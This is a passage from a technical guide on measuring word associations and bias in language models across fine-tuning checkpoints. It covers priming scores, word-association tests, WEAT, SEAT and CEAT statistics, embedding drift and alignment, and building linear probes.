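Priming was much weaker, but still present, in contexts from a different theme, such as questions about countries after a text about colours. When two texts on different themes were inserted together, each primed as much as it did alone. The keyword's starting probability predicted priming much less well when the text was in the prompt and the weights didn't change.

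Three presentations of the text were enough to produce the pattern, which took about 60 training steps when the text came up only once every 20 batches. In the earlier study by Sun and colleagues, a model that had seen 200 rewordings of a false fact still recalled the fact's keywords 10,000 steps after the last rewording. Its recall fell quickly at first and then levelled off, so a measurement taken immediately after training overstates what will remain.

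### What the authors could not explain

A memorization score can't stand in for a priming score in one model, even if the two moved together in another. Sun and colleagues tracked both scores over the first five training steps, and they rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM 2 despite having the same architecture, so architecture can't be the whole reason. These results also suggest that surprising keywords don't prime more only because the model has to change more to learn them. A keyword that starts at a probability of 0.00001 can become up to 100,000 times as likely in its own text, while one that starts at 0.1 can become at most ten times as likely. If that were the whole explanation, the two scores should rise together during training. Sun and colleagues write that they don't yet know the mechanism.

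Two methods can reduce priming. The "stepping-stone" method makes the keyword less surprising by rewriting the text so that related words lead up to it. One text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion, and the rewritten version first describes them as bright red-orange. On the texts that had primed most, the method cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Ordinary rewording reduced priming less, which supports the idea that surprise is a cause of priming and not only a sign of it.

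The other method cancels the largest 8% of the weight changes after the 20 insertions and keeps the rest. The priming score fell by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, while memorization stayed largely intact. PaLM 2 also predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Cancelling 4% had only a mild effect. Sun and colleagues found this method by accident and can't explain why it works either. The right percentage is probably not universal. In their 2024 study, on an older model, cancelling the top 20% of the weight changes from learning a false fact erased the fact itself.

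These percentages may not reflect all 12 keywords. The main text describes the stepping-stone test as covering 48 texts from all 12, but the appendix lists most of the remedy experiments among those run on only four. The percentages are also hard to interpret without the starting scores. A priming score of 1 means no change, so a 75% cut from a score of 4 removes the effect entirely, while the same cut from 100 leaves the keyword 25 times as likely as before training.

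### How the priming score can mislead

The priming score is an average of ratios, and a ratio can be very large when its denominator is tiny. In this invented example, a model has learned a text about vermilion, and an analyst tests it in three other contexts.

| Context | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted water | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 | 4.61 |
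| Sand | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Sunset | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.0037 | 0.0040 | 34.3 | 1.77 |

The priming score is high, at 34.3, but the average probability of "vermilion" has risen only from 0.37% to 0.40%. With 10,000 sampled answers per context, the word would appear about 121 times in total instead of 110. Nearly all of the score comes from the polluted-water context, where "vermilion" would still appear only once in 10,000 answers.

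The geometric mean is less sensitive to a single extreme ratio. It is the exponential of the average change in log-probability, here exp(1.77), or 5.8. It also gives equal weight to proportional rises and falls. If a word's probability doubles in one context and halves in another, the average ratio is 1.25, which looks like an increase, while the geometric mean is 1. Taking the logarithm of the finished priming score, as Sun and colleagues do for their correlations, still leaves the result sensitive to extreme ratios. In this example, ln 34.3 is 3.54, twice the average log change.

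A report should therefore give the average probability before and after, the geometric mean of the ratios, and the ratio and starting probability for each context. With hundreds of contexts, the median ratio and the range can replace the full list. The arithmetic mean of the ratios is also useful for comparison with the Outlandish results. The report should include the same figures for the control run. Which figure matters most depends on the use. For a colour word, the average probability is probably enough. If the word were part of a dangerous instruction, an increase from one in a million to one in 10,000 could be the most important finding.

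### Word-association tests for chat models

When the probabilities aren't available, the analyst can ask the model to make associations and count its choices. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test in this way. They named the method the LLM Word Association Test in the published version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). The prompt gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about family and half about careers. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

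(share of family words given to Julia) + (share of career words given to Ben) − 1

The score is 1 if every choice fits the stereotype, −1 if every choice goes against it, and 0 if the choices are balanced. If Julia gets three of seven family words and Ben gets six of seven career words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 ≈ 0.29.

That is the worked example in the 2024 paper, but the formula printed above it gives a different answer because it divides by the number of words each name received. Julia received four words, three of them about family, and Ben received ten, six of them about careers, so the score would be 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The printed formula is also undefined when one name receives no words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) uses the version that divides by word category, which is the better choice.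 Comparing scores from two studies requires checking which version each used.

The test found stereotyped associations, including ones about race and gender, in chat models that looked unbiased on standard benchmarks. However, it is a coarse measure of change because it records only the model's choices, not their probabilities. Suppose a model always writes the likelier of two names, and the probability of "Julia" after "wedding" falls from 0.95 to 0.55. The model's answer stays the same, but a much smaller further drop, to 0.45, would change it. An analyst who has the weights should therefore measure the probabilities of the two names directly.

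A score of 0 is also ambiguous. A model with no preference scores about 0, and so does a model that writes "Ben" after every word, because it gets all the career words "right" and all the family words "wrong". Researchers should report the two shares as well as their sum.

### Comparison with human associations

Psycholinguists collect association norms by giving many people a cue word and recording the first word that comes to mind. One collection, the Small World of Words, has answers for more than 12,000 English cues. An analyst can use these norms as a reference point outside the model by measuring how highly each checkpoint ranks people's most common answer.

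*Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses such data in five tasks. In the simplest, the model is given a cue, such as "accept", and picks the strongest associate from three words: the most common human answer ("receive"), an answer that only one person gave ("love"), and a random word ("souls"). In another task, a chat model lists 30 associates in order, and the score depends on where the most common human answer appears. In the remaining tasks, the model has to find the word that connects five cues, or the most closely related pair among three words. Chat models and older word embeddings often reached 80% or more on the multiple-choice task, where guessing gives 33%. No model came close to human performance on all five tasks.

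Song and colleagues prompted the chat models but used cosines for the embeddings, and they warn that some of the differences may reflect the method and not the models. Measuring a model one way before fine-tuning and another way afterward would create the same problem. Song and colleagues also counted any rank worse than third as 4. This keeps a few very bad ranks from dominating the average, but the score won't change if an associate drops from 4th place to 30th during fine-tuning. The uncapped rank is better for comparing checkpoints, and the probability of the human answer is better still.

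Word association norms can be used to detect the effect of training. In the conference abstract *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on individual people's answers from the Small World of Words. For cues outside the training data, the most common human answer had a median rank of 1, compared with 3 for untuned models. They also adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the sampled answers are, until the fine-tuned model's answers were as diverse as people's. This is sensible if the aim is to imitate people, but using a different temperature for each checkpoint could hide a real loss of variety when comparing them, so the analyst should also report results at one fixed temperature.

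Closer agreement with the norms isn't always an improvement, because people's answers contain stereotypes. If a trainer deliberately weakens the link between "nurse" and "she", the model's agreement with the norms on those words should fall.

### What goes wrong between checkpoints

A prompted test's score depends on how the model answers as well as on its associations, and fine-tuning changes both. Suppose the starting model writes "wedding – Julia", as asked, but a later checkpoint groups the words by name: "Julia: home, wedding. Ben: office, salary." A program that looks for the next name after each word would assign Julia's words to Ben and find no name for Ben's. The score would change even if the model's associations hadn't. Models also give answers that weren't among the options. Song and colleagues report "stock" as an answer to "garters" when the choices were "lace", "sweaters" and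 "stockings". It helps to read some raw answers from every checkpoint and report how many the program could interpret.

Some checkpoints reason at length before they answer, which can affect scores much more than layout does. Apsel and Jones ran 15 of the word-association tests on Claude Opus 4.1 with its reasoning setting off and then on. The average score dropped from 0.589 to 0.181 with no further training. Scores hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.519 and 0.491) or for Llama 3.3 70B when they prompted it to think step by step (0.462 and 0.461). They found no corresponding drop for words without social content, so reasoning didn't weaken associations in general. If post-training teaches a model to reason before answering, a lower score may result from the reasoning and be weak evidence about the underlying association. The analyst should use the same reasoning setting at every checkpoint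 and, ideally, test with reasoning both on and off.

Refusals are harder to handle, because there is no neutral way to score them. Suppose the starting model answers all 50 runs of a test with an average score of 0.60, and a later checkpoint refuses 20 runs and averages 0.60 on the other 30. Counting refusals as 0 gives the checkpoint a score of 0.36, which looks like a weaker association. Leaving them out gives 0.60, which doesn't show that the model now often declines to answer. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, first estimate the probability of a valid answer and then separately estimate the association among valid answers. In their data more than 98% of answers were valid, so the separation made little difference. It matters more when refusals are common, but even then the second estimate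 may be too low, because a model may refuse the prompts that would have produced the strongest associations.

Missing answers can also be easy to overlook in a published average. Bai and colleagues state that models never refused the word-association tests, but in their supplement they leave cells blank where a model refused to respond. In the main replication, the smallest Llama 2 chat model has blanks for six of the 21 tests, including three of the five with the highest average scores across models. Its overall score of 0.028 therefore comes from a set of tests that tend to produce lower scores than the set behind GPT-4's 0.390.

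Word order alone can produce an apparent association. If the list alternates between family words and career words, and a checkpoint tends to alternate between Julia and Ben, the score is 1 or −1 depending only on which name comes first. Shuffling the words and the names for each run brings the average score back towards 0. Apsel and Jones used 50 shuffled runs for each test. The unit of analysis is the whole list rather than the single word, because the model's earlier choices are part of the input for its later ones.

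Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of the instruction's wording. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues report the gender and career test for the largest Llama 2 chat model under three versions of the prompt. The scores, each averaged over 50 runs, were 0.036, 0.377 and 0.652, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. The weights were the same throughout, so a shift of 0.3 between two checkpoints would be unremarkable unless it appeared under every wording.

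The most serious problem arises when the starting model is a base model, which continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Given the Julia and Ben prompt, it may add more words to the list or start a story. The few answers that a program can interpret may be close to random, with an average score near 0. After instruction tuning, the model does the task and scores 0.5, but the tuning may have taught the model to do the task without creating the association. A sorting task with known answers, such as labelling "apple" and "hammer" as fruit or tool, can test for this. If performance on it rises along with the association score, the starting model's score isn't a usable baseline.

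Adding a few solved examples to the prompt helps a base model follow the format, provided that the examples use unrelated words and are the same for every checkpoint. Another option is to write the test as plain text that both models can continue, such as "The person who planned the wedding was named", and compare the probabilities of "Julia" and "Ben". The sum of the two probabilities also needs checking, because if it is only 0.00005, the comparison is between two answers that the model almost never gives.

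## Measuring associations in embeddings and hidden states

An analyst can also measure associations by comparing the vectors inside the model instead of prompting it. This works for both base and chat models because the model doesn't have to follow an instruction or answer in a particular format. But the result depends on which vectors the analyst compares, and a change to the whole vector space can alter a score even if the association hasn't changed.

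### WEAT step by step

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Suppose X is "nurse" and "librarian", Y is "engineer" and "scientist", A is "she" and "woman", and B is "he" and "man". Each target word gets a score:

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

If "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with "she", 0.40 with "woman", 0.20 with "he" and 0.10 with "man", its score is the female average minus the male average, or 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. A positive score means the word is closer on average to the female words than to the male ones.

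The analyst then compares the two sets of target words:

difference = mean score of the words in X − mean score of the words in Y

effect size = difference / standard deviation of the scores of all the words in X and Y

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a published set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The effect size was 1.50 when they compared 25 flowers with 25 insects, using 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. It was 1.81 when they compared eight male names with eight female names, using career and family words. They caution that these effect sizes don't mean the same thing as in the human test, because the "subjects" are words, not people.

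Researchers still use WEAT, although Lin and Li conclude in their survey that tests that use prompts predict a model's behaviour better than tests that use embeddings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports WEAT effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 alongside tests of how six models rate job candidates.

### A smaller difference with a larger effect size

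The scores in this example are invented, and the standard deviation is the population version, which divides by the number of words.

| | Starting model | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| librarian (X) | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| nurse (X) | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| engineer (Y) | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| scientist (Y) | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Difference between the sets | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
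| Standard deviation | 0.141 | 0.051 | −0.090 |
| Effect size | 1.41 | 1.96 | +0.55 |

The difference has halved, but the effect size has risen because the words within each set now have more similar scores, and the standard deviation has fallen by more than half. Someone who saw only the effect sizes would conclude that fine-tuning had strengthened the stereotype. A report should therefore give both figures at every checkpoint. It should also give the mean cosines used to calculate them, since the score of "nurse" can fall because the word moved away from "she" or towards "he".

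The effect size also can't exceed 2 when the two target sets are the same size. The standard deviation covers all the target words, so it includes the gap between the sets and is always at least half the difference between their mean scores. The effect size is exactly 2 if every word in X scores 0.5 and every word in Y scores −0.5, and also if they score 0.01 and −0.01. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, and once they separate cleanly, it hardly increases if the association grows stronger.

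The usual labels for effect sizes are hard to apply here. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) treats effect sizes above 0.5 as medium and above 0.8 as large. Those thresholds come from research in which the effect size is usually the difference between group means divided by the spread within each group, which has no upper limit.

Software can also compute the standard deviation in different ways. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended WEAT to sentences in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, and they note in the supplementary materials that the original code used the sample version, which divides by the number of words minus one. This version would give effect sizes of 1.22 and 1.70 in the example above. With 16 target words the two versions differ by only about 3%, but the analyst should still use the same code for every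 checkpoint. The sample version also lowers the maximum effect size for 16 words to 1.94, so the 1.81 for names and careers was already close to the maximum.

### Testing the change

Suppose WEAT gives a p-value of 0.03 for the starting model and 0.08 for a later checkpoint. The two results may hardly differ, so the analyst has to test the change itself to find out whether the association weakened.

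A permutation test can do this. The analyst subtracts each target word's old score from its new one and compares the average change in X with the average change in Y. In the table, these averages are −0.14 for X and −0.04 for Y, a difference of −0.10. The analyst then reassigns the four words to X and Y, two to each, in every possible way and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of these splits with a difference at least as extreme as the real one. Two of the six splits give a drop of 0.10 or more, so p = 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The halving in the example could easily be due to the choice of words.

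The number of words, like the number of runs, limits how small the p-value can be. In a one-sided test, where the analyst predicts the direction of the change beforehand, the minimum is 0.05 with three words in each set (20 splits) and about 0.00008 with eight in each (12,870 splits). A two-sided test, which counts extreme results in both directions, doubles the minimum, so with three words per set the p-value can never be as low as 0.05.

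Published versions of the test differ. Caliskan and colleagues describe shuffling the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the target words. The formula also counts only splits that give a strictly larger result than the real one, so with a small set of words the p-value can be 0. May and colleagues include ties, so the real split always counts. They list every split if there are no more than 100,000. Otherwise, they draw 99,999 at random and add one to the count, which makes 0.00001 the smallest possible p-value.

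The original code instead fitted a normal curve to 100,000 random splits and calculated the p-value from it. Caliskan and colleagues could therefore report p-values below 0.0000001, which are too small to get by counting 100,000 splits. May and colleagues found that their own data didn't always follow a normal curve, so counting splits is safer.

The two target sets can end up with different sizes if the analyst drops words that the tokenizer splits. The original test statistic adds up scores, which gives the larger set more weight. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) adjusts the statistic for unequal set sizes. It also notes that a negative effect size with a one-sided p-value above 0.95 is a significant result in the opposite direction. An analyst who looks only for p-values below 0.05 would miss an association that fine-tuning had reversed.

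Even a small p-value concerns only the choice of words in one pair of checkpoints, so attributing the change to the training content still requires control runs.

An analyst can also score each target word separately instead of dividing the words into two sets. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation names on their closeness to female and male words, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. An analyst could similarly correlate the change in each occupation's score after fine-tuning with how often the training stories describe a man in that job. If the stories caused the change, the scores should usually have changed most for the occupations they mention most.

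### From words to sentences

GloVe gives each word one vector, but a language model computes a new hidden state for the word in every sentence. In the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), May and colleagues therefore placed each word in simple templates, such as "This is Adam" and "Adam is here", and applied the WEAT formulas to the vectors of the whole sentences. The templates contain as little meaning as possible so that the score mostly reflects the word.

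"On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders" tested seven models that turn text into vectors. The simplest averages the GloVe embeddings of the words in a sentence. WEAT uses the same word vectors, so this model is a useful check on the method. Its effect size on the test that compares European American and African American names on pleasantness was 1.41 for single words and 0.52 for template sentences. Much of the difference between a WEAT score and a SEAT score can therefore come from the templates.

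Across the models, sentence tests were significant more often than word tests, even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller. One likely reason is that the permutation test treats every sentence as a separate observation, and eight templates turn each name into eight sentences. An analyst can avoid this by averaging each word's score over its templates before testing, or by keeping all of a word's sentences together in each permutation.

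Other results from SEAT were harder to explain. One test measures whether a model links maths with men more than it links the arts with men, and another does the same for science. The two should give similar results. In BERT, an early Google language model, the p-value was 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. In the first GPT model, it was 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues suggest that the sentence templates may carry more meaning than they intended, or that the cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in these models. They conclude that SEAT can detect a bias but can't show that a model has none. Even if fine-tuning brings a SEAT score to zero, the association may still be present in other words or sentences.

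*Mind Your Bias* (2022) describes a variant of SEAT that uses the hidden state of the word itself instead of a vector for the whole sentence. This is usually the better choice for measuring one association, because there is no agreed way to represent a sentence as a single vector. May and colleagues had to vary their method by model, using the hidden state of the last word for GPT, that of a special marker at the start for BERT, and an average for others.

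The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan introduced in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2020), replaces the templates with sentences that people have written. For each word, the analyst collects up to 10,000 sentences from Reddit and records the word's hidden state in each. One draw consists of picking a single sentence at random for every word and calculating the WEAT effect size from those hidden states. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of effect sizes, which CEAT combines into a weighted average:

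combined effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

where dᵢ is the effect size in draw i and vᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, one within the draw and one between draws. Draws with less noise therefore count for more. The distribution is often more informative than the average, because it shows whether an association holds in most contexts or only in some.

CEAT's p-value needs careful interpretation because it depends on the number of draws. The test divides the combined effect size by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Taking a hundred times as many draws makes the standard error about ten times smaller, even though the test still uses the same few dozen words. With enough draws, almost any nonzero average effect size becomes statistically significant. The permutation test on words doesn't have this problem.

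Natural sentences can also contain the association being measured. In "She works as a nurse", the word "she" comes before "nurse" and affects its hidden state, so a high cosine between the two may come from the sentence rather than from what the model has learned. Leaving out sentences that contain any of the attribute words helps. When comparing checkpoints, the analyst should use the same sentences for every checkpoint and keep them out of the training data. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) applies CEAT to a model before and after fine-tuning it to reduce bias. The training and test sentences came from separate Reddit datasets.

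### Choosing the vector

A language model has several vectors for "nurse": the word's row in the input embedding table, a hidden state at every layer, and the word's row in the output embedding table, which is used to produce the scores. Some models use the same table for input and output (tied embeddings), while others use separate tables.

LoRA on the attention weights leaves the embedding tables frozen, so WEAT on the input embeddings gives the same score at every checkpoint, however much the model's behaviour changes. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained models on ten sentences in which the right word has a close synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". They tracked a score that combines the model's output probabilities with the cosines between embeddings. Under LoRA, the embedding table didn't change at any step, but the score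 jumped on several sentences, so the jumps came from the probabilities.

Full fine-tuning can cause a milder form of the same problem. If the input and output tables are separate, a word's input embedding changes only when that word occurs in the training data, apart from weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly. A control word that never occurs in the data will therefore look stable even if training has disturbed its associations elsewhere in the model. But every row of the output table can change, because each training step lowers the scores of all the words that weren't the right answer.

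Hidden states reflect changes to any of the earlier layers, so they are usually the best choice after fine-tuning. In most current language models, a word's hidden state depends only on that word and the words before it, so "nurse" has the same hidden state in "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift". In "Adam is here", the name has no context at all. The context that matters must come before the word, as in "At the hospital she met a nurse".

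If a word has several tokens, the hidden state of its last token is the only one that can reflect the whole word. Some researchers instead average the hidden states of all its tokens. *Global Voices, Local Biases* compares several ways of extracting vectors and finds that WEAT is most sensitive when it uses the average over a word's tokens and over all layers. However, averaging over layers can hide a change that affects only a few of them.

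Choosing a layer after seeing the results has the same drawback as choosing word pairs afterwards. The analyst can name one layer in the plan, or report the score at every layer and correct for the number of tests. Late layers need particular care because they prepare the prediction of the next word. The hidden state of "nurse" in those layers may reflect the words that usually follow it more than it reflects nursing.

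### Which layers fine-tuning changes

In early research, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*) compared BERT before and after fine-tuning on several tasks. They trained classifiers on the hidden states, measured similarity without labels, and experimented on individual layers. Fine-tuning mainly changed the last layers, and the model kept its knowledge of grammar. The depth of the change depended on the task. Learning to answer questions about a passage, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, caused fairly shallow changes, while learning to identify the grammatical links between words changed most of the model.

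They also found that fine-tuning had less effect on sentences from outside the task's domain. Testing only on such sentences may therefore underestimate the change, while testing only on sentences like the training data may overestimate how far it spreads. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* also found that fine-tuning is conservative, in that it pushed examples with different labels further apart but preserved the original structure of the space.

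These results come from small models trained on narrow tasks, so they don't justify measuring only the top layers of a current model. The drift that Kaplan and colleagues linked to forgotten facts was in a middle layer. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Llama and Qwen models on mathematics. In one version they added a penalty for changing the directions along which each weight matrix acts most strongly. The penalty kept hidden states closer to those of the starting model. On six tests outside mathematics, the average score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 54.1 to 52.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 53.4 with the penalty. The researchers applied the penalty equally to every layer they protected, so their results don't show which layers matter most.

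### When the whole space moves

A rotation of the whole space leaves every cosine within a checkpoint unchanged, so it doesn't affect WEAT. The "rotation" in the name of the fine-tuning method above refers to directions in the weight matrices, not to the space of hidden states.

Adding the same vector to every word vector (a translation) changes the cosines between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), whose cosine is 12/13, or about 0.92. The two points are as far apart as before, but they have moved relative to the origin. Fine-tuning on a single format or tone could have this effect if it adds nearly the same vector to every hidden state.

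A translation can look like a weaker association. Suppose that "nurse" and "she" both have the embedding (1, 0), and "engineer" and "he" both have (0, 1). The WEAT scores are 1 for "nurse" and −1 for "engineer", so the difference is 2. Adding (2, 2) to all four embeddings changes the scores to 0.08 and −0.08 and reduces the difference to 0.15. The effect size is 2 in both cases, because the translation reduces the difference and the standard deviation by the same proportion. If the difference in scores falls sharply between two checkpoints but the effect size doesn't, a translation is one possible cause.

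Centring corrects for this. At each checkpoint, the analyst calculates the average vector of a large reference set of words and subtracts it from every vector before taking cosines. In the example, the reference average would also have moved by (2, 2), so the centred vectors would be the same before and after. The reference set should contain thousands of words unrelated to the test. Centring two different vectors on their own average always gives a cosine of −1 between them, and centring on the average of the target words could remove the change the analyst wants to measure.

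A few dimensions with very large values can also distort cosines. Suppose that after centring, the vector for "nurse" is (6, 1, 0) and the vector for "she" is (6, 0, 1). Their cosine is 36/37, or about 0.97, but without the first dimension it would be 0. If fine-tuning reduces both sixes to twos, the cosine falls to 0.80, even though the other dimensions are unchanged. The first dimension may reflect something unrelated to the association, such as how common a word is.

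One solution is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation across the reference words. Another is to remove the few directions along which the reference words vary most. Removing directions works equally well if the space has rotated, but dividing works less well because a rotation can spread one large dimension over many. Either method may remove part of a real association, so the analyst should report the result with and without the correction.

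### Comparing old vectors with new ones

WEAT compares words within a checkpoint. To find out how far "nurse" itself has moved, the analyst has to compare its old vector with its new one, and then rotation matters. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best matches the old space to the new one. The analyst chooses anchor words that fine-tuning shouldn't have affected, centres both sets of vectors, and finds the rotation R that minimises

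Σ ‖R × old vector of anchor i − new vector of anchor i‖²

The orthogonal matrix R that best aligns the old anchor vectors with the new ones can be computed exactly. If the columns of the matrices O and N contain the old and new anchor vectors, and the singular value decomposition of NOᵀ is UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ (which may include a reflection). The analyst applies R to the old vector of "nurse" and measures the cosine between the result and the new vector. Any remaining distance between them shows how far "nurse" has moved relative to the anchors.

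The analyst should use more anchors than the hidden state has dimensions. A hidden state may have 4,096 dimensions, and using only 500 anchors leaves most of the rotation unconstrained, so words outside the anchor set may appear to have moved when they haven't. The analyst should also leave some unaffected words out of the anchor set to test the alignment. If those words fit much worse than the anchors, the alignment isn't reliable.

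Hidden states from two models trained from different random weights need to be aligned before comparison, because their dimensions have no shared meaning. Alignment is often unnecessary for two checkpoints of one fine-tuning run. For the whole space to rotate, every layer that reads the hidden states would have to change to match, which is unlikely in a short run. A single concept direction may still turn by a large angle, and alignment could partly hide this, so it is best to measure drift both before and after alignment.

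Nearest-neighbour overlap does not require alignment. The analyst lists the ten words closest to "nurse" at each checkpoint and counts how many appear on both lists. If seven do, the overlap is 0.7. The lists can also show what changed, for instance if "paramedic" and "surgeon" have replaced "she" and "midwife". The tenth and eleventh words are often almost equally close, so a small change can swap them. Repeating the measurement on the starting model with different sentences shows how much overlap to expect when the model has not changed.

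Representational similarity analysis compares the similarities among a whole set of words at two checkpoints. For 100 words, the analyst calculates the cosine of each of the 4,950 pairs at both checkpoints, then the correlation between the two lists of cosines. A correlation near 1 means that pairs that were relatively similar before are still relatively similar. The correlation describes the space as a whole but can miss a change in a single association. If only the cosine between "nurse" and "she" changes, the other 4,949 stay the same and the correlation hardly moves. Using only the 99 cosines that involve "nurse" makes the measure more sensitive to this change.

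The correlation is also unaffected by uniform changes. If three pairs have cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1 after, the correlation is exactly 1, although every pair has become less similar. The average change in the cosines, here −0.2, should appear next to the correlation.

The table lists how each measure responds when the whole space moves and the words keep their positions relative to one another.

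| Measure | Whole space rotates | Same vector added to every word |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Rises | Rises |
| Drift after centring and alignment | Stays at 0 | Stays at 0 |
| WEAT difference | Unchanged | Can change |
| WEAT difference after centring | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Stays at 1 | Can fall |
| Similarity correlation | Stays at 1 | Can fall |

### Learning a pair can move its vectors apart

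All these measures assume that a stronger association brings two vectors closer together. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, tested what happens to the vectors of two tokens when a model learns that one follows the other. The learning took place in the prompt and didn't change the weights. They repeated a pair of tokens many times, ended the prompt with the first token, and checked whether the model predicted the second. They measured the change as

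change = cosine of the pair at repetition r − cosine of the pair at its first appearance

using hidden states from the last layer. They tested six open base models with between one and nine billion parameters. The pairs covered 17 levels of starting similarity, from a cosine of 0.1 to 0.95, with 12 pairs at each level.

The models learned the pairs with 90% to 100% accuracy, but moderately similar tokens moved apart, so an analyst who saw only the falling cosines would have concluded that the associations were weakening. Kolling and colleagues connect this separation with a neuroscience theory that moderately similar memories become more distinct, while very similar or very different ones stay as they are or move together. The effect was stronger when the second token was close to many others that could have taken its place, which they measured as its median cosine with a sample of 1,000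 tokens.

A model can learn to predict "she" after "nurse" without the hidden states of the two words becoming more similar, because it compares the last hidden state with the output embedding of "she", not with its hidden state. Fine-tuning may not move pairs in the same way as the learning Kolling and colleagues studied, because fine-tuning changes the weights and they studied learning without weight changes. However, the LoRA runs by Prakash and Dontabhaktuni show that a model can learn to predict a word through its weights while every input embedding stays fixed.

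Their analysis also explains why close synonyms are hard to separate by fine-tuning. A model with tied embeddings prefers "longing" to "yearning" by an amount equal to the dot product of the last hidden state with the difference between the two words' embeddings. If the embeddings are nearly the same, this difference is short, and a training step that favours "longing" also helps "yearning". Early in training, when both words are still unlikely, the gap grows at a rate roughly proportional to

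1 − cosine of the two words

The cosine of "longing" and "yearning" is about 0.85, which gives a rate of 0.15. For a word whose nearest competitor has a cosine of 0.30, the rate is 0.70, or 4.7 times as fast. (The paper gives the ratio as 5.7, which doesn't match its formula.) In many of the paper's runs, the probability of the right word kept rising but never exceeded that of its synonym. The evidence is limited to ten hand-picked sentences and five models, but it suggests adding the closest synonyms of every target word, measured with the same vectors, to the word lists.

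The most direct way to measure whether a model has learned to prefer "she" to "he" after "nurse" is still to subtract the log-probability of "he" from that of "she". If this difference grows while the cosine between the hidden states of "nurse" and "she" falls, the model's preference has shifted toward "she", and the falling cosine isn't evidence of a weaker association.

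## Reading concepts with probes across checkpoints

An analyst can look up the vector for "nurse", but no single word's vector represents harmfulness or truth. A probe can measure such concepts because the analyst defines them with examples. Applying probes to a series of checkpoints gives a curve that appears to show how the concept changed in the model, but the curve can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

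### Building a probe

The analyst starts with two sets of texts that differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else. For gender, these could be pairs such as "My aunt repaired the fence" and "My uncle repaired the fence". If all the texts about women were set in hospitals and all those about men on building sites, the probe would detect hospitals rather than gender. A few hundred texts are usually enough.

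The model then processes each text, and the analyst records one hidden state per text from one layer. This can be the last token's hidden state or an average over the last few tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight.

The simplest probe is the difference of means:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = d · (h − (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2)

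where μ₁ is the average hidden state of the texts with the concept and μ₀ the average of those without it. A positive score means that h is closer to μ₁ than to μ₀. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then d is (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and a new text with the hidden state (2.8, 4) scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

The other common choice is logistic regression, which estimates a probability:

P(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

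Fitting it means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimise

−Σ [y ln P(h) + (1 − y) ln(1 − P(h))] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The score is w · h + b, and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

Logistic regression usually separates the groups better than the difference of means because it accounts for how much each dimension varies, but the difference of means has nothing to tune. The penalty in logistic regression matters because a hidden state often has more dimensions than there are texts. With 450 texts and 4,096 dimensions, some boundary will separate the training texts under almost any labelling, even a random one, so accuracy on the training texts is not useful evidence.

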